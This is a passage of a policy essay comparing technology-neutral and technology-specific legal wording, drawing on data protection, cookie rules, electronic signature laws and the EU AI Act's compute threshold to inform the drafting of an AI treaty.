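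AI models are the latest test of neutral wording, because their parameters contain no readable list of people, yet users can sometimes get a model to reproduce personal details from its training text. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data. The Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, for a common position. In December 2024 the Board replied that the answer depends on the model. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or of getting it through ordinary questions, is insignificant, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

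This is a sensible reading of the old wording and shows that it can cover new technology, but it gives developers no certainty. A model that passes today may fail next year because researchers have found a better way to extract its training data, even though neither the law nor the model has changed. Compliance with a treaty duty worded in terms of dangerous capability could change in the same way. The parties may want that, since the danger would have increased, but a government could be in breach over a model it had approved in good faith.

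### A rule written for cookies

The ePrivacy Directive's rule on access to users' devices has had a more mixed record. Websites in 2002 already used cookies, small files that they store on a visitor's computer to recognise it later. The preamble mentions cookies and spyware, but the rule itself covers anyone who stores information on a user's device or reads information already there. At first, they had to explain this and let the user refuse. Since a 2009 amendment, they have needed the user's consent, unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested.

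The wording also worked well for the tracking methods that followed cookies. Some companies recognise a browser by its combination of settings, fonts and screen size, a method called fingerprinting that stores no file on the device. In 2014 European regulators concluded that the rule covers fingerprinting when a company reads this information from the device. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board extended the reasoning to some tracking by IP address and to tracking pixels, which are invisible images used to detect when somebody opens an email or a page. The rule also applied to Google from the start, because it binds anyone who accesses a device. The confidentiality rules in the same directive, by contrast, depended on the definition of a communications service.

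But the rule assumes that tracking happens through a person's device, which is the kind of assumption Birnhack warned about. As a result, it covers both too little and too much. It does not apply to a company that tracks customers by matching their email addresses across several shops' sales records, because the company never touches their phones. Yet it does apply to a website that only uses a cookie to count its visitors, which helps explain why Europeans click through so many consent banners. In November 2025, when the wording had been in force for more than twenty years, the Commission proposed exceptions for some low-risk uses.

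### What a treaty would have to do without

The number of years in force is a poor measure of durability. GSM's exclusive right to its radio band lasted 22 years, longer than the neutral definition of a communications service, which lasted 18. Both outlived their usefulness, because the GSM right kept out a newer technology and the service definition left people unsure whom it covered. The definitions of a network and of personal data did better, because they stayed in force and kept covering what they were meant to cover.

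Even these definitions needed institutions to apply them. Regulators decided that fingerprinting resembles a cookie, judges decided when an IP address identifies somebody, and lawmakers intervened when the definition of a service no longer made sense. *Protection of Personal Data* (2021), a factsheet on EU case law, notes that the EU's first data protection directive required independent supervisory authorities as early as 1995. Even so, it took eight years from the Belgian regulator's first letter to establish that SkypeOut was covered. The CJEU took only about sixteen months of that, and the rest went on correspondence, a fine and proceedings in Brussels.

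Suppose the risk ban, with its key word "develop", had to work without such bodies. A company in one country trains a model, a company in a second trains it further on biology, and a company in a third connects it to laboratory equipment. Only the combined system could help a novice make a pathogen. Each government could argue, as Google did, that its company supplies just a part of the system. If the parties followed the reasoning in the SkypeOut case, whoever offers the finished system would be responsible for all of it. Under the reasoning in the Gmail case, perhaps nobody developed it. An EU court could choose between these readings and bind everyone, but each party to an AI treaty could choose whichever reading suited it.

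Convention 108 has no court of its own, but national regulators and courts interpreted its terms in each country, and EU law supplied much of the remaining interpretation. Its parties could also tolerate some disagreement. If Norway and Turkey interpret "personal data" differently, companies that operate in both have more work to do, whereas rival states that disagree over "unacceptable risk" in an AI treaty have far more to lose.

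The most direct remedy would be a treaty body that could issue binding interpretations, if the parties would accept one. Without one, drafters can look for hidden assumptions before signing by testing each definition on companies that divide up the work in unusual ways. In 2002, for example, the telecoms drafters could have tested theirs on Hotmail, which was then almost six years old.

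## Electronic signatures as a comparison of the two kinds of wording

Between 1995 and 2000, several legislatures had to decide when an electronic signature should have the same legal effect as one in ink. Utah and Germany named a technique. A UN commission and then the US Congress described what a signature is for, and the European Union combined the two approaches. Electronic signatures are therefore the closest thing to a natural experiment on the two kinds of wording. Telecoms and data protection law show how long a wording can last, but seldom how well a different wording would have worked for the same problem.

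### What a digital signature does

An electronic signature can be as simple as a typed name or a PIN. A digital signature is an electronic signature that uses public-key cryptography. The signer has two linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone may look up.

*Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle 1996) describes how a digital signature works. The signer's software condenses the document into a short number, called a digest, which would almost certainly change if anyone altered the text. It then transforms the digest with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient reverses the transformation with the public key and calculates the digest again from the document. If the two digests match, the holder of the private key signed exactly this text.

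RSA, the best-known method, works even with tiny numbers. Let the public key be the pair 33 and 3, the private key 7 and the digest 4. The signer raises 4 to the seventh power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

4^7 = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16

The signature is 16. The recipient raises it to the third power and again keeps the remainder, which is the original digest:

16^3 = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4

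A forger could work out the private key by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys typically use numbers of about 600 digits, which are far harder to split.

The arithmetic cannot show whose key it is, so a forger could publish a key under somebody else's name. A certification authority therefore checks a person's identity and issues a certificate that ties the person to the public key. It also cancels certificates, for instance after a theft. The laws in Utah and Germany were largely about these authorities.

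### Two laws that named the technique

Utah's Digital Signature Act became law on 9 March 1995. It gave special legal status to signatures made with an "asymmetric cryptosystem", its term for public-key cryptography, if a licensed authority had certified the key. Licensed authorities had to post a financial guarantee, use trustworthy computer systems, employ trained staff and undergo an annual audit. Unlicensed authorities could operate, but their customers did not get the Act's legal presumptions. The original Act let only lawyers, financial institutions, title companies and some public bodies apply for a licence, and it empowered a state office to approve particular cryptosystems. Utah dropped both provisions in 1996.

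Biddle mainly objected that a consumer who failed to take reasonable care of a private key could be liable for unlimited losses, much more than someone whose credit card was stolen. More than ten other states were nevertheless preparing digital signature laws by 1996.

Utah had no licensed authority until 19 November 1997, more than two and a half years after the Act was signed (Jueneman, 1997, *Utah Licenses Digital Signature Trust*). The first licence went to a subsidiary of a local bank. In December 2005 Phil Windley, the state's former chief information officer, welcomed a plan to repeal the law because nobody was using it, though he still thought digital signatures could work if Utah issued one with every driving licence (Windley, 2005, *Erasing the Digital Signature Law*). The repeal took effect on 1 May 2006. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* notes that notaries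 could still perform electronic notarisations under existing law.

Germany's law, which came into force on 1 August 1997, was stricter in one respect because it required every certification authority to have a licence, as the translation *German Digital Signature Law* shows. The telecoms regulator granted the licences and certified the authorities' own keys. But the law did not make a digital signature equal to a handwritten one. People still had to sign by hand wherever another statute required it, so they had little reason to pay for the new technique.

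Demand for the technique was weak anyway. *Durch Sicherungsinfrastruktur zur Vertrauenskultur*, a German study of its prospects, found that demand in pilot projects came mainly from communication between public authorities. In early 2001 the German parliament replaced the law to comply with an EU directive, after which, Strothmann notes, certification authorities no longer needed official authorisation.

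Both laws tied public-key cryptography to a licensing system that few people wanted. Obsolescence did not cause their failure, since the technology spread across the internet during those years, mostly to secure connections to websites. A treaty could make the same mistake by tying a sound measure, such as training compute, to procedures that don't suit how developers work.

### Asking what a signature is for

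The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) used technology-neutral wording in its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a text for legislatures to copy. Its drafters followed a method called functional equivalence. They asked what a paper requirement achieves and accepted any electronic method that achieves the same.

In the guide it published with the law, UNCITRAL (1999) lists several functions of a signature, such as identifying a person, showing personal involvement in the act of signing, or proving that someone was at a certain place and time. Article 7 requires only two functions, identifying the person and indicating approval of the content. The method must be "as reliable as was appropriate for the purpose", in light of all the circumstances and any agreement between the parties.

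A typed name at the end of an email might therefore be enough to order printer paper but not to sell a ship. The drafters considered setting a separate electronic standard for each kind of signature, but feared this would tie the law to the technology of the time. They also warned against requiring electronic documents to be more secure than paper ones.

The US Congress went further in the E-SIGN Act of June 2000, which has no general reliability test. An electronic signature can be any sound, symbol or process that a person adopts intending to sign. The Act also limits states' ability to give one technology a higher legal status, which cast doubt on Utah's technology-specific law. Utah had just adopted a neutral uniform law that many states share.

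Udell (2002), in *Utah's PKI experiment*, recalls being dismayed that E-SIGN gave no guidance on keys or certification authorities, then accepting that government should not prescribe such things, and then wavering again. Utah's neutral law accommodates both views. Under the provisions quoted in the Utah Office of Administrative Rules' *Post-Session Follow-up on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a state agency may specify the type of electronic signature it requires, so the detailed rules under the statute can name a technique.

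The UN Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts put the neutral approach into a treaty. The General Assembly adopted it in November 2005, and it entered into force in March 2013. By 2025 it had only about twenty parties, including Singapore and Russia but not the United States or Germany. Electronic trade grew enormously without it, since countries could pass similar laws on their own. Separate national laws could not achieve the aims of an AI treaty, because each state's restraint depends partly on what the others do.

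### The European Union's two tiers

The EU's electronic signatures directive of December 1999 used both neutral and specific wording. Its lower tier barred courts from rejecting a signature merely because it was electronic, whatever the method. Its upper tier automatically gave a signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one if the certificate and the device used to create the signature met detailed requirements. Between these tiers, the directive defined an "advanced" signature, which had to identify the signer and reveal later changes to the data. The wording of this definition was neutral, but in practice it mainly described public-key signatures.

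The European Commission's *Report on the operation of Directive 1999/93/EC* (2006) found that all 25 member states had adopted the directive's general principles, but that people used the upper tier, known as qualified signatures, "much less than expected". Simpler methods were more widely used, and most online banks relied on one-time passwords, which met only the lower standard.

The Commission concluded that the directive had largely achieved its legal aims and did not clearly need revision. Eight years later the EU replaced it with the eIDAS regulation, which applies directly in every member state and keeps the tiers of signature. *Types of electronic signatures and seals*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, explains that only a qualified signature has the same legal status as a handwritten one, while the others can serve as evidence. A qualified signature still requires an approved device,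 but the word "device" is functional enough to now cover both a smart card and a secure machine that a company operates for customers who sign by phone.

Germany repealed its electronic signature law. Its VAT law had referred to technology defined in the signature law and now uses open wording, according to VATupdate's *Qualified electronic signature and electronic data interchange* (2021). Repealing a technology-specific definition can thus leave outdated references in other statutes.

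Cagal and Bicakci (2024), in *Evaluating the Usability of Qualified Electronic Signatures*, judge that qualified signatures have not achieved significant market success, even under eIDAS. The EU's 2024 revision keeps the tiers but tries to lower the cost. It requires each member state to offer a digital identity wallet, due around the end of 2026, that lets people make qualified signatures free of charge for private purposes.

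### How much of this is due to the wording

| Law | Wording | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, 1995 | Specific | Little used, repealed in 2006 |
| Germany, 1997 | Specific | Replaced in 2001 |
| UNCITRAL model law, 1996 | Neutral | Later texts revised its rules |
| US E-SIGN Act, 2000 | Neutral | Still in force |
| EU directive, 1999 | Mixed | Upper tier little used, replaced by eIDAS |

Part of neutral wording's apparent advantage in the table comes from what each law counts as a signature. Under E-SIGN, a click on an "I agree" button can be a signature. People were clicking such buttons before Congress acted and would probably have continued without the law. A Utah digital signature counted only if somebody had first built the certification system. There are also no comparable usage figures for the neutral laws, because nobody registers typed names and clicks.

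Cost also mattered, because qualified signatures in 2006 usually needed a smart card and a reader, and some documents had to remain readable and verifiable for more than 30 years. The Commission thought the main obstacle was economic. A bank had little incentive to let customers use its signing tool elsewhere, partly because it might be liable if something went wrong, and more neutral wording would not have changed that.

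Demand also varied, even where the rules were similar. In an undated working draft, the Kantara Initiative, an industry group, puts active users of national electronic identity schemes below 1% in countries such as Austria and Finland. This is weak evidence, but it contrasts sharply with Estonia, where digital signing is routine under the same EU rules. Estonia uses public-key signatures, and its government put the keys on a compulsory identity card, much as Windley wanted to do with driving licences.

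Legal tradition complicates the comparison between countries. According to UNCITRAL's guide, a stamp or printed letterhead can satisfy a signature requirement for certain sales in some countries, while other laws require handwriting and witnesses. A technology-neutral statute changes little where courts already accept almost any form of signature. People who are used to signing by hand may also not notice when a law permits alternatives. In a survey described in the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Why Reducing Bureaucracy Fails When It Comes to Signatures* (2026), most adults in Germany did not know that new rules let them do without handwritten signatures in everyday transactions.

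The EU's experience is the best evidence because both tiers operated in the same countries at the same time. Users mostly chose the cheaper and less demanding tier, which shows that people avoid costly procedures they can do without, but not that they would have avoided a cheap technology-specific one.

### What neutral wording left unsettled

Article 7 is flexible, so nobody can be sure in advance which method is reliable enough. UNCITRAL's guide lists thirteen factors that may matter, including the size of the transaction, trade customs, insurance and the cost of alternatives, and adds "any other relevant factor". Two companies could agree on a method, but according to the guide, even their agreement is not conclusive evidence of reliability.

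The test also gave dishonest parties a way to try to escape contracts. Suppose a buyer orders steel by email and the price then falls. The buyer could admit sending the email but argue that a typed name was not reliable enough for such a large order. The 2005 Convention closed this loophole by also accepting a method if the evidence proves that it in fact identified the signer and showed the signer's intention.

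The Convention also corrected the assumption in the 1996 wording that the signer was a party to the deal. It replaced "approval" with "intention", which covers a witness, who signs a document without approving what it says.

UNCITRAL then moved gradually towards specific rules. Its 2001 model law on signatures gave extra legal effect to methods that met listed criteria. Its 2022 model law lets an authority designate reliable services in advance, and courts presume those services are reliable unless somebody proves otherwise. This in effect added an official list to the open test, because businesses wanted legal certainty before a dispute arose.

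UNCITRAL says that neutral rules are meant to accommodate future developments "without further legislative work". Yet it has adopted five more texts on electronic commerce since its 1996 model law. A note by its secretariat (UNCITRAL, 2026) proposes merging all six and describes their uptake as uneven. Some of the later texts cover new subjects, but others fix problems in the 1996 law. That law attributes a message to a person if it came from a system "programmed by, or on behalf of," that person. This suited the computers of the 1990s, but it fits poorly when a company buys a ready-made AI agent and lets it place orders. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a 2024 model law instead attributes the action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

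Signatures that cross borders raise a more practical problem, since an official's software must read a foreign signature file and check the certificate. The Commission found in 2006 that Europe had "isolated" islands of applications, each with its own certificates, and that most member states had written national standards. The 2022 model law accepts a foreign service if its reliability is substantially equivalent, but authorities are to judge equivalence by recognised international standards. Neutral law could remove the legal objection to a foreign signature, but software still needed a common format to read it.

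AI inspectors would face a similar difficulty. Two states that accept a technology-neutral duty to limit dangerous capabilities might still be unable to compare their test results unless they had agreed on the tests.

### If a named method fails

Laws on electronic signatures also have to work when somebody breaks the mathematics behind the signatures. A large enough quantum computer could factor the numbers that RSA relies on, so the US standards agency NIST has published post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. On 2 December 2026 the US government urged organisations to switch to them as soon as possible. Eight large technology companies supported the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

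Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. They did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include any used for signatures.

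Suppose a signature algorithm were broken, so that a forger could calculate private keys from public ones. If a statute named that algorithm and presumed its signatures genuine, victims would have to disprove forgeries until the legislature acted. The Utah Act would have done better because it named the whole family of public-key algorithms. Post-quantum signatures also use a public and a private key, so the state could have switched algorithms without amending the Act's central definition. Specific wording lasts longer if drafters name a broad family instead of its current best member.

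Germany's arrangement was more careful. An ordinance under the 1997 law required the regulator to publish a list of suitable algorithms, with an expiry date for each, and to review it every year. People who needed a signature to last beyond its algorithm's expiry date had to sign the data again with a newer method. The list resembles a treaty annex whose entries expire.

Under UNCITRAL's test, a broken method would stop counting as reliable without any amendment. But a business can apply the test only if it knows about the weakness, and Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings. An official with access to the findings could remove an algorithm from a list, and everybody could comply without knowing why, but attackers would also learn where to look. The US government's call avoided this problem by naming the methods to adopt instead of the ones to abandon.

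AI treaty drafters should take this argument for lists seriously. If a government learned of a cheap way to train dangerous models, it might not want to explain the method to every other party. A technical body could lower a compute threshold without publishing the method, whereas states applying an "unacceptable risk" test would have to share enough evidence to persuade one another.

New entries on a list can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. The attack affected no production systems. Cryptographers attack candidates for years before a standards body approves them, and the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at such attacks. A treaty body could similarly test a proposed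 compute threshold by asking researchers to reach a dangerous capability with less compute. Unlike the attack on HAWK, however, a successful attack on the threshold would produce a dangerous model.

### Willing signers and unwilling states

Signature law mostly helps people do what they already want to do. Two companies signing a contract normally both want it to be valid, and they can choose a safer method than the law requires. Under UNCITRAL's draft merged text, nobody has to use or accept electronic messages. By contrast, an AI limit applies to developers and governments that may want to exceed it, and those that do will look for a reading of the treaty that allows it.

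Few people used Utah's licensed signatures. Those who disliked them used something else, and little harm followed. If developers avoided a treaty's compute limit in the same way, the treaty would have failed. Neutral wording also gives people more choices in a law that recognises any reliable signature, but fewer in a treaty that forbids any dangerous system, so the treaty meets more resistance.

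Functional equivalence is also hard to transfer to AI because it needs an accepted original to compare the substitute with. The handwritten signature is such an original, even though, as Graux observes, it is only moderately reliable and owes its value mainly to habit. States have no such familiar standard for safe AI. The closest thing would be a known model's test results, used as a benchmark the way EU telecoms law uses the performance of optical fibre.

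The EU's tiers may transfer better to an AI treaty. A treaty could presume that developers who follow listed safeguards have complied, and require all others to prove that their own methods work as well. Few people paid for signatures with assured legal effect, because less certain ones usually sufficed and disputes were rare. AI developers would have more reason to follow the listed safeguards if the alternative was a long argument with inspectors before a training run could begin. The presumption would have to be rebuttable, or a developer could follow every listed safeguard and still lawfully build a system that everyone knew to be dangerous.

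## The EU AI Act and the ageing of compute figures

The EU AI Act is a closer comparison for an AI treaty than signature law, because it restricts developers who may not want to comply. Its drafters started in 2021 with wording they called neutral and had added a compute threshold by the end of 2023, so the Act shows how rapid change in AI affects both kinds of wording. However, it is a regional law, which the European Commission enforces and EU courts interpret.

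### A neutral definition with a list of techniques

In its April 2021 proposal, the Commission promised a definition of AI "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". Yet Pagallo (2025) points out in *LLMs meet the AI Act* that the proposal defined AI as software developed with the "techniques and approaches" listed in an annex. These were machine learning, methods based on logic and stored knowledge, and statistical methods, including search and optimisation. The Commission would have been able to extend the list without new legislation, so its claim to neutrality depended on keeping the list up to date.

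The proposal's definition of AI named techniques but was still broad. Under it, a bank that scored loan applicants with an ordinary statistical formula would have been using AI. National governments in the Council and much of the AI industry wanted to limit the definition to machine learning for legal certainty. Grady, of the think tank ITIF, argued that the broad definition penalised technologies that pose no new risks, and wanted the definition to cover only specific approaches. Supporters of a broad definition replied that a narrow one would leave harmful systems outside the law.

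The final text of the Act has no list of techniques. It uses the same OECD definition as the Framework Convention, based on the ability to infer outputs, so a system can qualify whether it learns from labelled examples, learns by trial and error or reasons from logical rules. The technical detail returned at a lower level, in the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition. Meyers and colleagues observe that these guidelines are less neutral than the Act, but that the Commission can revise them regularly.

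### Systems without an intended purpose

Most of the 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI. It banned a few, such as social scoring, and placed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. The duties that applied to a system depended on its intended purpose. None of these rules depended on a particular technique, so they looked likely to last.

The draft Act did depend on each system having a specific purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while lawmakers were still working on the text. People could use it to write a letter, mark an essay or compare job applicants, and OpenAI had not built it specifically for any of these tasks. Other companies could also build the underlying model into their own products. The drafters had made the same kind of mistake as the telecoms lawmakers of 2002, whose definition was neutral between techniques but assumed that the industry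 would stay organised as it was.

Lawmakers could have kept the original structure, since a model can do harm only when somebody uses it. The company that sold a recruitment tool would have been responsible for the model inside it. But such companies said they could not take responsibility for a model that somebody else had trained, and model developers said the same about uses that other people had chosen. Meyers and colleagues add that some risks seemed to come from the models themselves, whatever the use, and that one model might have been subject to different rules for each purpose.

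In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for "foundation models", a term that appears 62 times in its amendments by Pagallo's count. Negotiators then discussed a stricter tier for the most capable models. In a joint paper that November, France, Germany and Italy objected that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", and that two tiers would breach its neutrality. They wanted codes of conduct for model developers instead. DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, raised a similar objection.

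The three governments conflated whether a rule applies to models or uses with whether it is neutral between techniques. A rule on models applies at an earlier stage than a rule on uses, but it can still be neutral. A duty for any model that "can perform a wide range of tasks" would cover a model built in a way nobody has yet tried. Their argument is much stronger against a compute threshold, which singles out a particular way of making models capable. Their position also suited their own industries, since France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha developed models that the rules could cover. Negotiators nonetheless agreed on two tiers in December 2023.

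### How the threshold works

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many distinct tasks competently. Providers of such models must document them, summarise their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

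A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This wording is technology-neutral, but a company would find it hard to apply to its own model. The Act therefore presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider has to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception, though under the Act this should succeed only "exceptionally". The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results and number of users.

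The arrangement is close to the annex version of the mass-harm treaty, but adds an official who can act against a model below the threshold. It would also treat the two hypothetical models differently. The weather model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but it only forecasts the weather, so it isn't a general-purpose model and the presumption rightly does not apply. The pathogen model took 10^24 FLOP. If it is a general chatbot that is good at biology, the Commission could designate it. If it only does biology, it isn't a general-purpose model either, and the systemic-risk rules do not apply however dangerous it is. The neutral term "general-purpose" causes this gap, and lowering the compute threshold would not close it.

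Companies wanted to know whether their models had "significant generality", so the Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 with an "indicative criterion". A model meets it if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose this figure to match models with at least a billion parameters. It acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality, and its guidelines give examples of models above 10^23 FLOP that are too specialised to qualify.

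The Commission must also keep the 10^25 threshold in line with the state of the art. It can change the figure by a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. This is much faster than adding Novichoks to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, which took 600 days, and no single government can veto the change.

### Whether the addition made the Act more durable

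The AI Act article that warns against treating neutrality and durability as synonyms is based on nine policy documents, including the Act itself. It concludes that the broad definition of AI and the specific rules on general-purpose models both made the Act more durable, and that without the rules on models the Act would have been badly out of date when adopted. The article accepts that the compute threshold partly breaches neutrality, but considers it more important that the new rules widened the Act's scope.

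Meyers and colleagues, by contrast, warn that the threshold "may quickly become a poor proxy for risk". The supporters and advisers of the project behind the paper included Amazon, Microsoft, the technology services company TCS and Belgium's telecoms regulator. CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the paper, but Amazon and Microsoft sell access to many AI models and probably prefer fewer rules on them. Readers can compare the paper's technical claims with other evidence.

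The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of the same amendment. The new category of general-purpose models, which lawmakers defined by function, widened the Act. The compute threshold only determines which of these models are subject to the extra duties. Lawmakers could have added the category without the threshold, and the Act would still have covered ChatGPT. The example is good evidence for adding a rule when a neutral text turns out to have a gap, but much weaker evidence on whether compute was the right thing to measure.

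Pagallo is more pessimistic than either. The Commission promised a "single future-proof definition of AI" in 2021, but the final Act has five definitions of AI systems, models and their capabilities and risks. Pagallo thinks the law lost its neutrality between the two and that lawmakers will have to revise it too often. One of his precedents is the EU's law on electronic money, which lawmakers adopted in 2000. Online payment services such as PayPal soon made it obsolete, but lawmakers didn't replace it until 2009.

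### The Act after the 2026 omnibus

Lawmakers amended the AI Act within two years of publishing it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The package kept the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a June press release on the Parliament's approval. The Council gave its final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

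The omnibus mainly gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk uses. These rules require results, such as adequate accuracy and human oversight, and leave the details to technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028.

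The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The part of the Act with a compute threshold therefore took effect on time, while the more technology-neutral part had to wait for further detail.

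The comparison is not entirely fair, because high-risk rules affect far more companies than model rules do. The model rules also lack formal standards, and the Commission relies instead on a voluntary code of practice that model developers helped to draft. But the delay shows a drawback of neutral wording that would be more serious in a treaty. If states agreed to keep AI risks "acceptable" and left the details to a technical committee, the duty might have little practical effect until the committee finished.

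The omnibus also added a ninth prohibited practice to the Act, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. The new ban covers AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, and it applies from December 2026. The first eight bans mostly describe practices without reference to a technique, and they have not become obsolete, but lawmakers had left out a harm that later became common. Neutral wording helps a rule remain applicable when techniques change, but it does not ensure that a list of harms is complete.

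Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks they only give the EU more time. The changes fit Pagallo's prediction of frequent revision only loosely, because missing standards and worries about competitiveness did more to cause them than any new technique did.

### How many models exceed the threshold

When negotiators chose 10^25 FLOP in late 2023, few models had been trained with that much compute. OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, took about 2.1 × 10^25 according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 models at or above the threshold. It put two of them above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 (46 times the threshold), and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Companies have since released several more generations of models, so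 both counts must now be considerably higher.

The largest training runs have grown by a factor of about 4.6 a year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses this trend to project the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP.

| Scenario | Start of 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

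The conservative scenario assumes that investment levels off, and the aggressive one assumes a boom that ends with a trillion-dollar cluster. In every scenario, a regulator with a fixed threshold would have far more models to supervise within a few years. Epoch counts only models that are publicly known and important by its criteria, and it counts a base model and its later versions once, so a law that treated each version separately would cover more models.

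Even the present count is uncertain, because many developers do not publish their training compute. A developer with records can apply a compute threshold precisely, but outsiders often have to guess. Epoch estimates some figures from a model's test scores, and checks on models with known compute show that this method is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method would give 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Epoch gives no figure for eight of the 33 models.

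*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) still described the EU threshold as static. The Act contains no formula for updating it. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. The Commission has had the power to make that change since the Act entered into force, which suggests that a fast procedure does not produce fast updates unless there is a deadline for using it.

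### Why one figure can fail in two directions

Raising the threshold makes sense if it is meant to pick out the most advanced models, but not if it is meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability, because developers need less and less compute to reach the same capability.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a fall by a factor of three each year, is almost the same, since it implies halving every seven and a half months. Suppose that a capability takes 10^25 FLOP to reach today. Three years contain 36 ÷ 8 = 4.5 halving periods, so it will then take

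10^25 ÷ 2^4.5 ≈ 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

Suppose also that the largest training run today takes 10^25 FLOP. If the largest runs keep growing by a factor of 4.6 a year, in three years the largest will take

10^25 × 4.6^3 ≈ 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Years from now | Compute needed for today's capability | Compute of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
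| 3 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 9.7 × 10^26 |

A threshold for a fixed danger has to fall with the middle column, while one for the frontier has to rise with the last column. After three years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 2,200. If the original threshold stays unchanged, it misses a model that reaches the dangerous capability with 10^24 FLOP and covers a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP that is far below the frontier.

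The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests that its compute threshold should follow the frontier. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen in 2026 would be just as dangerous in 2029, but it might no longer count as high-impact because better models had appeared. The Commission must also consider "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" when it adjusts the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold meant to capture a fixed danger, whereas more efficient hardware lets developers afford larger training runs, which is a reason to raise a threshold meant to follow the frontier. The Commission has to decide for itself which matters more.

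Treaty drafters could avoid this by stating what each compute threshold is for. They could also set two thresholds. The first would rise over time and identify models with untested abilities. The results of testing those models would determine the second, which would cover known dangers and fall over time. Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that was among the top five by training compute when it was released, which would raise the first threshold automatically. A treaty could use that definition, but inspectors would need to know the compute of every large training run to rank any one of them, and the rule would exclude the sixth-largest model however capable it was.

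A threshold that falls to track a fixed danger gradually loses one of its best features, which is that it exempts nearly everybody. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, so 4.4 × 10^23 would cost about $310,000. Many universities and small companies could afford that, even without any fall in the price of computing. The sixteen H100 chips that Scher and colleagues would allow in an undeclared cluster could complete such a run in about eleven months at full use.

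The rate at which compute requirements fall is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every five to fourteen months. Over three years, the shorter time would reduce 10^25 FLOP to 6.8 × 10^22 and the longer one to 1.7 × 10^24, a 25-fold difference. Their data also measured how well models predict text, which is quite different from making a pathogen. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most of the gains they could explain depend on scale, and that small models have improved much more slowly than people had assumed. If that holds for dangerous capabilities, a treaty could lower its threshold more slowly. In any case, a treaty that specifies a yearly reduction would need a way to correct it.

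### What reasoning models and distillation did to the proxy

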